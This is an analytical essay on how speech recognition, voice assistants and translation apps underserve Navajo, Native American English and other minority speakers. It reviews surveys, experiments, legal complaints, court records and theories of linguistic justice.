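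None of these experiments retrained a recognizer on Native American English. Doing so would require new recordings, because the Pacific Northwest collection that Scott and colleagues used has only eight Yakama speakers, too few to train a system on some and test it reliably on the rest.

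## What surveys and experiments show about the people misunderstood

An error rate measures how many words a recognizer gets wrong, but not how often the speaker tries again, gives up or feels embarrassed. *This Wasn't Made for Me* is the survey that comes closest to measuring these effects on Navajo speakers. Between July 2023 and August 2025, Liang and Wassink questioned people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson, some in interviews and others online. They recruited 494 people and analysed the answers of the 215 who met the study's criteria and had completed nearly all the questions.

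### Twenty-five people in Tucson

The Tucson group had 25 members, most of them Native American, including speakers of Navajo, Yaqui and Tohono O'odham. The researchers found them through the Pascua Yaqui Cultural Center and a centre for Native American students at the University of Arizona. The table compares some of their answers with those of the whole sample.

| Answer | Tucson | All four sites |
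|---|---|---|
| Voice technology doesn't seem to consider my cultural, ethnic or racial background | 72% | 53% |
| It takes what I say out of context | 76% | 51% |
| Speaking clearly enough takes too much physical effort | 60% | 37% |
| I feel self-conscious about how I speak to it | 44% | 27% |
| When it fails, I just stop using it | 80% | 50% |
| I would give voice samples or feedback to improve it | 76% | 75% |

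The Tucson group reported each of the first five problems more often than any other group. Part of the difference may come from the questionnaire. People in Atlanta, the largest group, answered an earlier version with five more problems to choose from, and they ticked the four problems shared by both versions least often. On the Gulf Coast and in Miami Beach, where people saw the same options as in Tucson, 57 percent said the technology ignored their background.

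Liang and Wassink call that answer "cultural/ethnic/racial exclusion", which is stronger than the statement people agreed with. The 80 percent figure is also ambiguous. The researchers treat it as complete abandonment of the technology, but everyone in the study had reported using voice technology regularly. Some people who ticked "I just stop using it" may have meant only that they stopped using it on that occasion.

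The figure for voice samples has a similar problem, because someone could say yes while intending to give only feedback. Asked whether they would pay for better recognition of their speech, 11 of the 25 people chose the answer that they would not pay and felt they should be compensated.

The 72 percent figure comes from a non-random sample of 25 people. Even if the sample had been random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 86 percent. The participants' average age was about 26, while most fluent Navajo speakers are over 40, and the paper does not give the number of participants who spoke Navajo.

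The survey also had no comparison group of standard-English speakers. In Tucson, 84 percent of participants said they repeated themselves when a system failed, but people everywhere do that, and the survey cannot show how much more often these participants had to. All the questions were about systems that recognize English, so the answers describe unequal performance but do not show how a person who speaks only Navajo manages without a product that supports the language.

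### Who gets the blame

One participant in Tucson, whose first language was Navajo, described an "automatic feeling of inferiority" around voice technology and a sense that it was not made for people like them. They said that when a system failed, it never occurred to them that something was wrong with the system. They always asked "what am I doing wrong", although they added that "it's really not your fault".

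Liang and Wassink call this combination a paradox, and they borrow an explanation from Barnini Bhattacharyya and Jennifer Berdahl's research on women of colour at work. That research found that ambiguous slights, such as being overlooked, tended to produce shame and self-blame, while clearer ones, such as being confused with another woman of colour, tended to produce anger at the person responsible. A failed voice command is also ambiguous, because users can rarely tell from the error message whether the cause was their accent, a noisy room or a poor connection. They also seldom see anyone else fail. Another Tucson participant wondered, "why am I the only one struggling with this".

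Timing may also explain some of it. When a request fails, users can change only the way they speak, so they look for the fault there. They may not think about who built the system, and for whom, until an interviewer asks.

It is unclear how common this self-blame is, because the paper gives no count and much of its Tucson evidence comes from the one Navajo speaker, whom it quotes on both halves of the paradox. Self-blame was most frequent on the Gulf Coast, where people were also the most likely to accept the failures and carry on.

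In a two-week diary study, *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) followed 30 African American users of voice technology. Participants answered questions and recorded one-minute videos about their experiences, often soon after they happened, so the study relied less on memory than a survey does. Five of the 30 blamed errors on the way they had spoken. Most blamed the technology, for instance because its designers had not prepared it for accents or slang. The paper's discussion nevertheless concludes that African Americans attribute errors to their race rather than to the system, which is hard to reconcile with these answers.

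Errors made 77 percent of the participants feel frustrated and about half feel angry. Six of the 30 said their race came to mind when errors occurred. Mengesha and colleagues chose the participants from 1,865 people who answered a screening survey, selecting people who already believed errors happened because of how they spoke, so the study cannot show how widespread that belief is among African Americans. It also had no participants from other groups, and the researchers, some of whom worked at Google, acknowledge that anyone might have trouble getting a phone to dial the right contact.

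Sometimes other people blame the speaker. Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, describe a grandmother who used Siri to make calls because she found the iPhone's screen difficult. Her relatives kept getting calls she had meant for someone else, some at night, and told her she must be saying the commands wrong. When they visited, they found she had been saying them correctly. The family replaced the iPhone with a flip phone and taught her to use speed dial.

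### Six harms

The grandmother's story comes from sessions with 16 people in Pittsburgh, most of them young adults and students. Wenzel and Kaufman recruited them with flyers, selected people with bad experiences of voice assistants, and gave priority to those with more than one language or culture. Each participant described a frustrating experience, drew the assistant as a person, and wrote it a love letter or a break-up letter. The researchers used this material to identify six harms that recognition errors can lead to.

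| Harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Relational harm | An assistant entered meetings incorrectly, and the user got the blame for missing them |
| Loss of service | The same user went back to a paper journal |
| Increased labour | Users repeated themselves or finished the task by hand |
| Identity and cultural harm | A user had to mispronounce relatives' names before the assistant would call them |
| Physical endangerment | A driver did not know where she was going because her navigation system could not understand her |
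| Emotional harm | Errors in dictating a text message with bad news made a hard moment worse |

The list is useful because a single wrong word can cause any of these harms, and word error rate (WER) measures none of them. The harms overlap, as the missed meetings show. The study included only 16 people, chosen for their bad experiences, so it can show that each harm happens to somebody but not how often. The researchers also relied on participants' own explanations of the errors. Most participants identified as Indian, American or both, and Wenzel and Kaufman name Indigenous users among the groups missing from their sample.

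Participants also reported problems in languages other than English. Two described relatives, native speakers of Hindi and Korean, whose regional accents assistants failed to understand even when set to those languages.

### An experiment with planned errors

None of the studies above can prove that errors cause the feelings people describe, because people who report many errors may differ from other users in ways that also affect their mood or confidence. An experiment can prove this if the researchers decide who gets the errors. Wenzel and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), with 54 Black and 54 white participants from five American cities who frequently used voice technology.

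The participants met a researcher on Zoom and believed they were testing a new assistant, but the researcher was listening to each request and playing a prepared reply. The replies were in a synthetic voice that resembled a white American woman's because popular assistants usually sound that way. Each person made 14 requests, such as asking for the weather or a song. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to get one wrong reply (7.1 percent) and the other half to get five (35.7 percent), regardless of how they spoke. Someone who asked for "Hello" by Lionel Richie, for example, might hear that the assistant was playing Adele's "Hello."

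Afterwards, participants completed standard questionnaires about their mood, self-consciousness and self-esteem. Black participants who got five errors were more self-conscious than those who got one, felt fewer positive emotions and had lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their social groups. They also gave the assistant a lower average rating, 4.46 against 5.30, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. White participants rated it 5.06 after five errors and 4.77 after one, but the difference was not significant.

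Participants were randomly assigned to get more or fewer errors, so the differences among Black participants are good evidence that the errors caused them. This is the only one of these studies that supports a causal claim about the person misunderstood. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Seek to Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants* describes white participants as not reacting as Black participants did, but the paper reports that their individual self-esteem also fell, though by less. The team had also predicted that errors would increase anxiety and other negative emotions in Black participants, but its summary of the results does not mention such an increase.

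The reason for the racial difference is less certain, because researchers cannot assign race at random. Wenzel and colleagues compare the errors to microaggressions, small and often unintended everyday slights that people of colour may take as a judgement on their group. In the Carnegie Mellon University article, Wenzel suggests that Black people suffer more from each new misunderstanding because they have already experienced so many. The experiment did not test this idea, because it varied the errors and not people's past experience. If Wenzel is right, Navajo speakers might well react similarly, particularly in families that remember schools punishing children for their speech. This is an inference, because the study included no Native American participants.

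The experiment is also limited as evidence about everyday use. The team based the higher error rate on the average word error rate of commercial systems for Black speakers in 2020, but the experiment counted failed requests, not wrong words. An assistant can sometimes carry out a request despite several wrong words, or fail because of one. The team deliberately set the lower rate below what white users typically get. The experiment therefore compared frequent failure with nearly perfect service, a wider gap than the one between Black and white users of real products. It also measured only how people felt immediately afterwards.

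*Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants watched videos of talks and then rated the speaker and the content. Errors in the automatic subtitles lowered both ratings. If a recognizer makes more errors for Yakama or African American speakers, their audiences may think less of them because of the recognizer's mistakes.

Wenzel and Kaufman suggest that assistants could reduce the harm by taking the blame and briefly explaining what the software got wrong. A token admission may not be enough. In the earlier experiment, several of the wrong replies were versions of "I didn't understand what you said", which already places the fault with the assistant, and Black participants' self-esteem still fell. Wenzel and Kaufman also considered having assistants say something affirming after an error. Some participants found remarks about their ethnic heritage intrusive, especially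 from a large company, and preferred a joke or a compliment on their taste in music. The researchers recommend testing all such messages before any company adopts them.

### Accommodation as unpaid work

Liang and Wassink describe accommodation as invisible labour, because accuracy scores don't measure it and people the system understands well never have to do it. The work includes repeating requests, suppressing one's usual way of speaking and staying calm when attempts keep failing.

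Besides speaking louder and more slowly, 84 percent of the Tucson group said they enunciated more, 72 percent changed their words and 36 percent asked someone else to operate the device. One said they thought about their speech far more than in daily life. A Gulf Coast participant used a "white voice" when they wanted Siri to respond immediately. In the diary study by Mengesha and colleagues, 28 of the 30 participants had changed how they spoke to get better results. Twenty felt bothered by having to do so, 16 felt frustrated and five felt self-conscious.

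Some of these adjustments are what anyone does on a bad phone line. Mengesha and colleagues cite an experiment in which people lengthened their vowels after a recognition error, which is not a feature of any regional dialect. Speaking clearly takes some effort, while putting on a "white voice" also means setting aside one's own dialect. The surveys do not separate the two well. In the diary study, 15 of the 28 people who answered agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology didn't understand their racial group, but eight strongly disagreed.

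A simple calculation gives an idea of the time involved. If each attempt at a request fails with probability e, independently of the others, the average number of attempts needed is:

1 / (1 − e)

At the experiment's lower rate of 7.1 percent, a person would need about 8 extra attempts to complete 100 requests. At the higher rate of 35.7 percent, they would need about 56. These figures assume that failures are independent, but a system that gets a relative's name wrong once will probably get it wrong again. People also lose time checking and correcting text. One woman in the diary study reread every word of her message, added and deleted some, and said she might as well have typed it.

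Changing how they speak does sometimes help people be understood, which gives them a reason to continue. For *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 English speakers. One could not get an assistant to set a timer until they switched from their Indian accent to an American one. The company's records of that exchange might show a satisfied customer with an American accent. If developers trained the next version on such recordings, the training data would include the altered speech but not the speech that had failed.

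Others decide the effort is not worthwhile. Another interviewee, who described their accent as African, gave up on a voice assistant after it repeatedly failed to understand them. One of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants could not get Alexa to add some spices to a shopping cart by either their English or their Hindi names, and concluded that he might need "accent training".

Asking these users for recordings gives them more work. An Atlanta participant told Liang and Wassink that recognition failures left them "embarrassed, sad, and defeated". The participant was still willing to contribute their voice so that the device would work for people like them, but expected payment. Liang and Wassink conclude that developers should not treat this willingness as a free resource.

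### Accents in synthetic voices

An assistant's voice can also make people feel that it was built for someone else. Michel and colleagues studied this with two speech synthesis services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. In the first of two surveys, 250 people listened to ready-made voices and picked each voice's accent from a list of five. They did not know that the services had labelled every voice they heard with their own accent. The table shows how often they agreed with the label.

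| Label on the voice | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Listeners who disagreed mostly thought the voice was American or British. Ratings of how natural and intelligible the voices sounded did not differ significantly by accent, and ElevenLabs scored higher than Speechify overall. A developer who looked only at these ratings would have missed the problem. Michel and colleagues point out that ElevenLabs' "Indian" and "African" voices may have scored well because people heard them as American or British.

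A second survey, also of 250 people, tested voice cloning, in which software imitates a person's voice from a recording. Listeners rated how closely each clone matched the original speaker's accent, giving Speechify an average of 69 percent and ElevenLabs 78.5 percent. Neither service did consistently worse with any of the five accents. The people interviewed also heard clones of their own voices, and several felt that Speechify had neutralized their accent or given them the wrong one. Some nevertheless liked the Speechify clone, describing it as polished and saying they might use it for a presentation at work.

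Offering a voice in a user's accent did not always help. One interviewee with an Indian accent said the only Indian voice available sounded nothing like them and sometimes felt like mockery, so they used the default voice. Another, who identified their accent as African, had concluded that American and British voices "were not meant for us".

The interviews took place in 2024, and both services may have changed since. The study covered only English and used broad labels, with one category for the whole of Africa. It included no Indigenous variety, so it cannot show how a Navajo speaker would react to a synthetic voice with a Navajo accent. Because one interviewee felt mocked, developers have a reason to ask Navajo speakers before releasing such a voice.

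## Complaints and case records from hiring and public services

Wenzel and colleagues' experiment measured how people felt minutes after an assistant misunderstood them. Complaints, lawsuits and public records can document later consequences, such as a lost promotion or an unpaid fine. They cannot show how common such consequences are, because few people complain and lawyers choose which cases to publicize. Many of these records also give only one side's account.

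### A promotion at Intuit

D.K. is a Deaf Pawnee woman who uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent. She worked five tax seasons for Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and earned a bonus each year. In 2024 she applied to become a seasonal manager, and Intuit rejected her after a video interview on a platform made by HireVue. On March 19, 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three other legal organizations filed a complaint for her with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

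The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* describes how the platform can turn speech into a score. The applicant records an answer to a prerecorded interview question. A speech recognizer transcribes the answer, a second program interprets the transcript, and a third scores the answer against the skills the job requires. The employer gets a report and can pass feedback on to the applicant. The score depends on the transcript, so if the recognizer gets half the words wrong, the other programs will treat those errors as part of the applicant's answer.

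D.K. answered about a dozen video questions, mostly about management problems such as an employee who arrives late. Intuit rejected her that August. In September she received an email advising her to give "more concise and direct answers", adapt her style to different audiences and "practice active listening".

It is unclear whether software scored D.K.'s interview. She believed that HireVue's system had written the feedback, because of the return address and the generic wording, but her complaint includes no transcript or score. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a trade publication, that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit also called the allegations entirely without merit. In *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace*, D.K. (2025) mentions "the people interpreting the HireVue results", so even on her account people may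 have made the decision. If Friedman is right, her lawyers have described product features that were not used to assess her.

Her complaint about captions is separate from that dispute. D.K. had asked for a human captioner so she could follow the questions. Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles, but she found no such option when the interview began. She used the automatic captions in Google's Chrome browser instead, which made mistakes, especially with complicated words. By her account, speech recognition affected her interview by garbling the questions. Intuit says it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

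### Her deaf accent and Native American English

The strongest evidence about D.K.'s own speech comes from her first year at Intuit. The company used software to transcribe calls and measure how closely employees followed a script, and her score was unexpectedly low. After meeting with her manager, she learned that the software was missing some of her words because of her accent. Supervisors told her they could not fix the measurement. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat, although customers had rated her well.

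This account comes from D.K. and does not involve HireVue's software, but it concerns a specific system and her own voice. The lawyers also cite a study in which speech recognizers got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

The lawyers' claim that HireVue's technology is likely to perform worse for speakers of Native American English is much weaker. They cite studies by Koenecke and colleagues and by Wassink and colleagues, but neither study tested HireVue, and only the second included Native American speakers. The lawyers never say that D.K. speaks a variety of Native American English. If she does, the complaint offers no way to separate its effect on a speech recognizer from the effect of her deaf accent.

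The ACLU (2026) made a similarly general claim in an October complaint against another vendor, Criteria Corporation, warning that AI video interviews can work less well for Indigenous speakers. The complaint mainly concerns a test of emotional intelligence.

### The legal claims and their status

D.K.'s lawyers cite three laws. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations and restricts tests that screen out disabled people. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in employment, and Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act covers both race and disability.

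The Title VII claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice excludes one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Federal regulators have long used a rule of thumb for this: they look more closely if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Native American applicants passed an interview, the ratio would be:

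35 / 50 = 0.70

That is below the threshold of 0.80. The complaint contains no such figures, which only the companies would have. Intuit may also have had too few Native American applicants to calculate a reliable rate.

No ruling, settlement or lawsuit appears to be public. Public Justice, one of the organizations representing D.K., listed no outcome on its page *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* in November 2025. The EEOC is not allowed to publish the charges it receives, so the case could have ended privately.

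The race claim has also become harder to pursue through the EEOC. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that the agency planned to close nearly all charges based solely on unintentional discrimination by the end of September 2025. Workers could still sue in federal court within 90 days of receiving a letter from the agency. D.K.'s charge also rests on the refusal to provide captioning, so the policy would not have required the EEOC to close it.

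### A Navajo patient in Farmington

There appears to be no public record of an automated speech or translation system failing a Navajo speaker in a court, hospital, benefits office or emergency call. In the closest case, a hospital did not provide a human interpreter.

Larry Williams, a 67-year-old retired boilermaker who spoke mainly Navajo, arrived confused and unsteady at the emergency department of San Juan Regional Medical Center in Farmington, New Mexico, on February 7, 2018. His wife, Lenora, who usually helped him talk to doctors, had to leave for her own dialysis, and the two daughters who stayed were not fluent in Navajo. The hospital treated him for a urinary tract infection and discharged him at about 3 p.m. He returned that night and died the next day of respiratory failure caused by septic shock.

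His family sued for malpractice. In the ACLU of New Mexico's *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment Against SJRMC on Breach*, filed in March 2023, their lawyers point out that the hospital's intake record listed Navajo as his primary language. They found nothing in his records to show that anyone had offered him an interpreter on that first visit. They asked the court to decide only whether the hospital had breached its duty to offer language help, not whether an interpreter would have saved him. The hospital opposed the motion, and no ruling on it appears to be public.

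*Why Language Assistance is Vital to the Health of Indigenous People* (Archuleta and Sanchez, 2023) reports that the doctor had not noticed a language barrier, although he said about 60 percent of his patients were Navajo. Williams' case became known partly because someone had entered "Navajo" on a form. A phone line with no Navajo option might record only garbled English or a call that ended early. The caller would probably ask a relative to call instead, and would have little reason to complain about a service that had never offered Navajo. D.K., by contrast, knew the software, and her manager had helped her find out why an earlier system had scored her badly.

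### Translation at the court counter

California's courts left a much fuller record. From about 2020 to April 2026, at least 32 county courts used an app called CA Court Translator at counters, clerks' windows and self-help centres. It transcribed speech and then translated the text. Legal aid groups obtained transcripts through public records requests and had qualified translators check some of them. California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026) includes these examples.

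| Speaker | Intended meaning | The app's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking court user | I have a DUI (a drunk-driving case) | I have an IUD (a contraceptive device) |
| Punjabi-speaking court user | I do not have so much money | I have so much money |
| Court employee | A plea of no contest | Spanish for "there is no competition" |

The first person wanted a final document, apparently for immigration proceedings, to prove they had paid. They used the English abbreviation, as Spanish speakers in the United States often do, but the app wrote *DIU*, the Spanish abbreviation for an IUD. It then translated *papeles*, which here probably meant immigration papers, as "paperwork". The employee eventually replied that the court had no cases for them.

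The app also failed to recognize English correctly. An employee was apparently telling someone with a $700 fine how to ask a judge to reduce it. The app transcribed this as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and translated that into Spanish word for word. The person with the fine could not have corrected the English, and the employee may not have known what the Spanish meant.

In another exchange, the app transcribed a court user's words as "Honda navi" and repeated them as the English translation. Its next translation was "Not alive handanovic". The employee said they didn't understand and, when the court user asked why, answered, "Because you don't make sense", and then, "We're done."

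California Rural Legal Assistance thinks the app probably misidentified the language. A system that has to choose from a fixed list of languages could misidentify an Indigenous language this way, but nobody has established what this person was speaking. The app may have misheard a language it supported, particularly since it conveyed the person's question "why".

These records are good evidence that the app made serious errors, because the transcripts preserve its output. They are weaker evidence of harm, since the advocates often had to infer what happened next. The advocates chose the examples and do not give the total number of exchanges, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. A survey that the National Center for State Courts presented in 2025 found that the courts had intended the app as a last resort for short, simple exchanges. Reviewers had checked some of the Spanish conversations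 but none in other languages.

Court employees reported that the app worked better in some languages than in others. They also said it mistranslated users who spoke "improper Spanish", a phrase that puts part of the blame on the speaker. Speakers of Mixteco, an Indigenous language of Mexico, do not appear in the published transcripts. In Santa Barbara County, self-help staff told them to bring their own interpreters.

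### Asylum claims

An asylum case shows how hard it can be to catch a machine's errors. Carlos, a Portuguese-speaking Brazilian who could not read, prepared his asylum papers in a California detention centre with a tablet's voice recorder and a translation app. He told the news site Context that the papers were "a terrible mess". The names of his city and state were wrong, and some sentences were reversed. His later translator thinks these errors led officials to refuse his first requests for release. He spent six months in detention, but the article includes no official decision confirming the cause.

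Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes Carlos as Afro-Indigenous. The app supported Portuguese, so his case is still one of unequal performance.

Speakers of Indigenous languages can also be at a disadvantage when people assume they speak Spanish. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that immigration officers held Elias Gonzales (a pseudonym), who speaks a Mayan language, for two months in 2025 without providing an interpreter. His first lawyer had interviewed him in Spanish, which he only partly understood, and filed an asylum application that left out important details. Gonzales also has a hearing problem, which may have made communication harder in any language. The article doesn't mention any automated tool.

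When a system doesn't support someone's language, it can block their claim before anyone has to interpret it. At one time, most people seeking asylum at the border needed an app called CBP One to get an appointment. The ACLU of Florida reports that the app was available only in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole, with limited features in Russian and Portuguese. The barrier was written language, but a voice system limited to the same languages would have excluded the same people. They may not be rare. Becker (2026) cites a news report that about 10 percent of the people a South Texas legal aid project worked with spoke an Indigenous language.

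### Language-access law and private products

In the United States, the duty to provide language help depends mainly on who provides the service. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars organizations that receive federal money from discriminating by national origin. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court applied this to a school system that had failed to help pupils who did not speak English. Hospitals and state courts that take federal money must therefore take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access, which can mean a free Navajo interpreter. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, though they can still complain to the government.

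Federal agencies had a similar duty under a Clinton-era executive order, which President Trump revoked in March 2025. The revocation did not repeal Title VI, which Congress enacted. Federal health rules also require a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical text, so a clinic that used software to translate such a document into Navajo would still need a qualified translator to check it.

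The Voting Rights Act requires counties with enough Navajo-speaking citizens who have limited English to provide election help in Navajo. The Act requires only spoken help for Native American languages that are historically unwritten, as Navajo is, even though Navajo now has an established spelling. Spoken help suits many of the people who need it most, such as Lenora Williams, who testified that she and her husband spoke Navajo but could not read or write it. Stevenson's *Settlement announced in Navajo Nation Human Rights Commission v. San Juan County* reports the settlement of a lawsuit over whether a Utah county had given Navajo-speaking voters effective language help.

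None of these laws requires Apple, Amazon or Google to add Navajo to a voice assistant sold to the public. But a federally funded hospital that used the same assistant at its front desk would still have to give Navajo-speaking patients meaningful access, even if the software couldn't recognize Navajo. Employers are likewise responsible for discrimination caused by tools they buy. D.K.'s lawyers also argue that HireVue itself is liable, partly because it acts as an employment agency when it screens applicants for Intuit.

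## Arguments over whether a default language is unjust

A company can lawfully sell a voice assistant that recognizes no Navajo, but the omission may still be unfair. The argument for a default is that developers have to begin with some language, since they must record somebody and nobody speaks a neutral one. In the United States, English is the obvious first choice, because most people speak it and anyone who learns it can talk to all the others who do. Serving the largest group first also does more good with the same money. A charity with no interest in sales could make this argument, so it is different from the companies' market reasoning.

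The need to start somewhere justifies supporting some languages before others, but not stopping after the first few. It is a weaker excuse now than it was when Apple released Siri in 2011.

### A common language and its price

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defends a common language but thinks its native speakers owe something in return. In *Linguistic justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), he welcomes the spread of English partly because it gives people a cheap way to communicate and organize across borders. His main reason, Robichaud explains, is that a shared language would let people around the world justify their demands to one another and would make it politically easier to move wealth from the rich to the poor.

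Van Parijs (2010), in *The linguistic territoriality principle*, describes how such a language can spread without anyone imposing it. People learn a language better when they expect to use it often, and a mixed group tends to speak the language that excludes its members least. If k(i, L) is how well person i knows language L, the group picks the L with the highest value of:

min k(i, L), taken over everyone present

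Suppose two sisters score 9 and 8 out of 10 in Navajo, and 7 and 6 in English. Their lowest score is 8 in Navajo and 6 in English, so they speak Navajo. If they add an assistant that scores 0 in Navajo and 9 in English, the lowest scores become 0 and 6, so the three use English. The sisters can still speak Navajo to each other, but they practice English every time they make a request to the device.

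Van Parijs accepts that a common language creates three injustices. Native English speakers benefit from other people's effort to learn English without sharing the cost. They also have better opportunities because they learned the language as children. Finally, giving one language a superior role shows less respect to people who identify with the others.

To address the first injustice, Van Parijs proposes in *Tackling the Anglophones' free ride* that each group contribute in proportion to how much it benefits. A tax on English-speaking countries could subsidize learners elsewhere, but he puts more hope in letting everyone else use what English speakers publish on the web. To address the second, he recommends making English easier to learn, for example by banning dubbing.

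These remedies do little for the people voice technology excludes. Free English web pages are no use to a grandmother who speaks only Navajo. Her bilingual granddaughter can read them, but if an assistant mishears her English, she has made the effort to learn the common language without getting its full benefit.

Both remedies also strengthen English, which makes the third injustice worse. To address this, Van Parijs would let each language be "queen" in some territory, where schools, courts and public offices use it and newcomers have to learn it. He wants to give its speakers equal dignity, and does not consider linguistic diversity good in itself.

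Van Parijs firmly concludes only that the official languages of the European Union may claim a territory, and he leaves open which other languages may do so. Navajo looks like a candidate, because the Navajo Nation has a territory and has made the language official. A reviewer in Times Higher Education thought some readers would object to his "rather arbitrary dismissal of the aspirations of smaller language groups". His principle would apply more readily to a tribal government's phone line than to Siri, because he doesn't want the rules to cover private conversation.

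### Costs that fall on one side

Other theorists of linguistic justice put more weight on the burden a default places on minorities. Patten and Kymlicka (2003), in *Language Rights and Political Theory*, point out that when politics takes place in the majority's language, everyone else must spend time and effort learning it or accept a marginal role. Majorities, who are often puzzled that minorities hesitate to switch languages, are just as reluctant themselves. In the European Union, they prefer to debate in their national languages rather than a foreign one.

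An institution cannot be neutral about language. De Schutter and Robichaud, in *Van Parijsian linguistic justice*, repeat Kymlicka's example that a court can replace a religious oath with a secular one, but it has to use some language. A voice assistant does too, so favouring one language does not by itself prove injustice. The dispute is about what the assistant's makers owe to speakers of other languages.

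Patten and Kymlicka distinguish two approaches. An institution can work in one normal language and provide help, such as interpreters, for people who do not know it well. Or it can recognize several official languages and let people use any of them, even if they are fluent in the majority language. The difference is large for Navajo because most of its speakers also report speaking English very well. Only the remaining speakers would have a claim to service in Navajo under the first approach, while all of them would under the second.

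In *Hey Siri, can you hear me now?*, Nee, Smith and colleagues (2022) apply linguistic justice to language software. They define it as equitable access to social, political and economic life for everyone, whatever languages or varieties they use. Their full article, *Linguistic justice as a framework for designing, developing, and managing natural language processing tools*, faults software that does not offer services in the user's "language of choice". This standard is closer to the official-languages approach, since someone fluent in English may still choose Navajo. But no product could offer every language someone might choose, and the definition does not specify how many languages are enough.

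Smith and colleagues note that poor recognition of a variety also gives its speakers a reason to switch to the standard variety, which can add to the stigma attached to their own.

Better recognition also carries a risk. Nee and colleagues warn about linguistic profiling, in which software infers someone's race or gender from their language and a company uses the guess to decide what to offer them. A recognizer that had learned the features of Native American English might make Native American callers easier to identify.

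### Navajo and an immigrant language of the same size

The linguist Heinz Kloss, whose view Patten and Kymlicka describe, separated tolerance rights, which protect the private use of a language, from promotion rights, under which public institutions use it. He thought immigrants should have only tolerance rights, while groups that have kept their language in a country for several generations should have both. On this view, Navajo would have a stronger claim than Hungarian in the United States even if the same number of people spoke each language at home.

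One reason for distinguishing immigrants from groups such as the Navajo is that immigrants know before they arrive that public institutions work in another language. This is less convincing for refugees and children, who may have had no real choice. It does not apply to the Navajo, because the United States expanded around them. Patten and Kymlicka add that territories in the Southwest became states only once English speakers outnumbered everyone else. The government also set up the boarding schools that punished children for speaking Navajo.

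American governments have suppressed immigrant languages as well. In 1918 Iowa tried to ban languages other than English in public places, on trains and on the telephone. A history of suppression alone therefore does not distinguish Navajo from every immigrant language, although a ban in one state was much milder than decades of removing Navajo children from their families.

A clearer difference between Hungarian and Navajo is that Hungarian has a country of its own. If every Hungarian speaker in the United States switched to English, the language would survive, and a company could still build a recognizer from recordings made in Budapest. Navajo has no comparable population of speakers outside the United States.

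Another weakness in the argument that Navajo has too few speakers to justify the cost is that the government helped to reduce that number. If schools had not punished children for speaking Navajo, there would probably be more speakers today, and more recordings. Nobody can say how many more, because languages also lose speakers without coercion. Van Parijs sums up that process as "the kinder the people, the unkinder the languages", meaning that when two groups trade, work together and intermarry, the weaker language gradually loses speakers.

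So history gives Navajo a stronger claim to public money for keeping the language in use. But it does not make a Navajo speaker's emergency call more important than a Hungarian speaker's, because each caller's claim to be understood depends on present need.

### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers, and described two kinds. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes a speaker less than they should because of prejudice. One of Fricker's examples is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to understand or explain an experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. Before American feminists coined "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, a woman who left her job because of it could find it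 hard to say what had happened to her.

*Diversity and Language Technology* (Helm, Bella and colleagues, 2023) argues that language software can cause hermeneutical injustice. It describes multilingual databases that connect the words of hundreds of languages through about 100,000 English word meanings. Swahili and Japanese have different words for cooked and uncooked rice, but a database that links them through the English word "rice" loses the difference. The paper calls this techno-linguistic bias. The design makes a tool less accurate in some languages, so their speakers have to simplify what they say to fit the favoured one.

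A Navajo assistant could have the same fault. The woman in Shiprock who wants to call her sister would say *shádí* if the sister is older and *shideezhí* if she is younger. If her phone's contact list has only a "sister" label, the assistant might recognize either word correctly and still call the wrong person. Zaugg (2022) likewise lists both unequal access and tools that damage a language's integrity among the problems its speakers face.

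The translation errors in the paper are weaker evidence. A popular translator turned "My brother is three years younger than me" into a Hungarian sentence about an older brother. Helm and colleagues attribute this to Hungarian's lack of a common word for a brother of any age. But Hungarian has an ordinary word for a younger brother, and the English sentence makes clear that the brother is younger. The translator could have expressed the idea but used the wrong word, an error that better training might fix. Their claim that biased systems "can only express concepts" from dominant cultures fits the databases better than the translator.

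The paper also defines the Māori word *teina* as an older sibling of the speaker's own sex, when it means a younger one. This mistake illustrates the paper's own point, since a fluent speaker would probably have caught it.

Some speech recognizers, such as the English system that cannot write *ł*, make a language impossible to express. This fits the definition of techno-linguistic bias, but it fits hermeneutical injustice poorly, because a Navajo speaker has the words for what she means and other Navajo speakers understand her.

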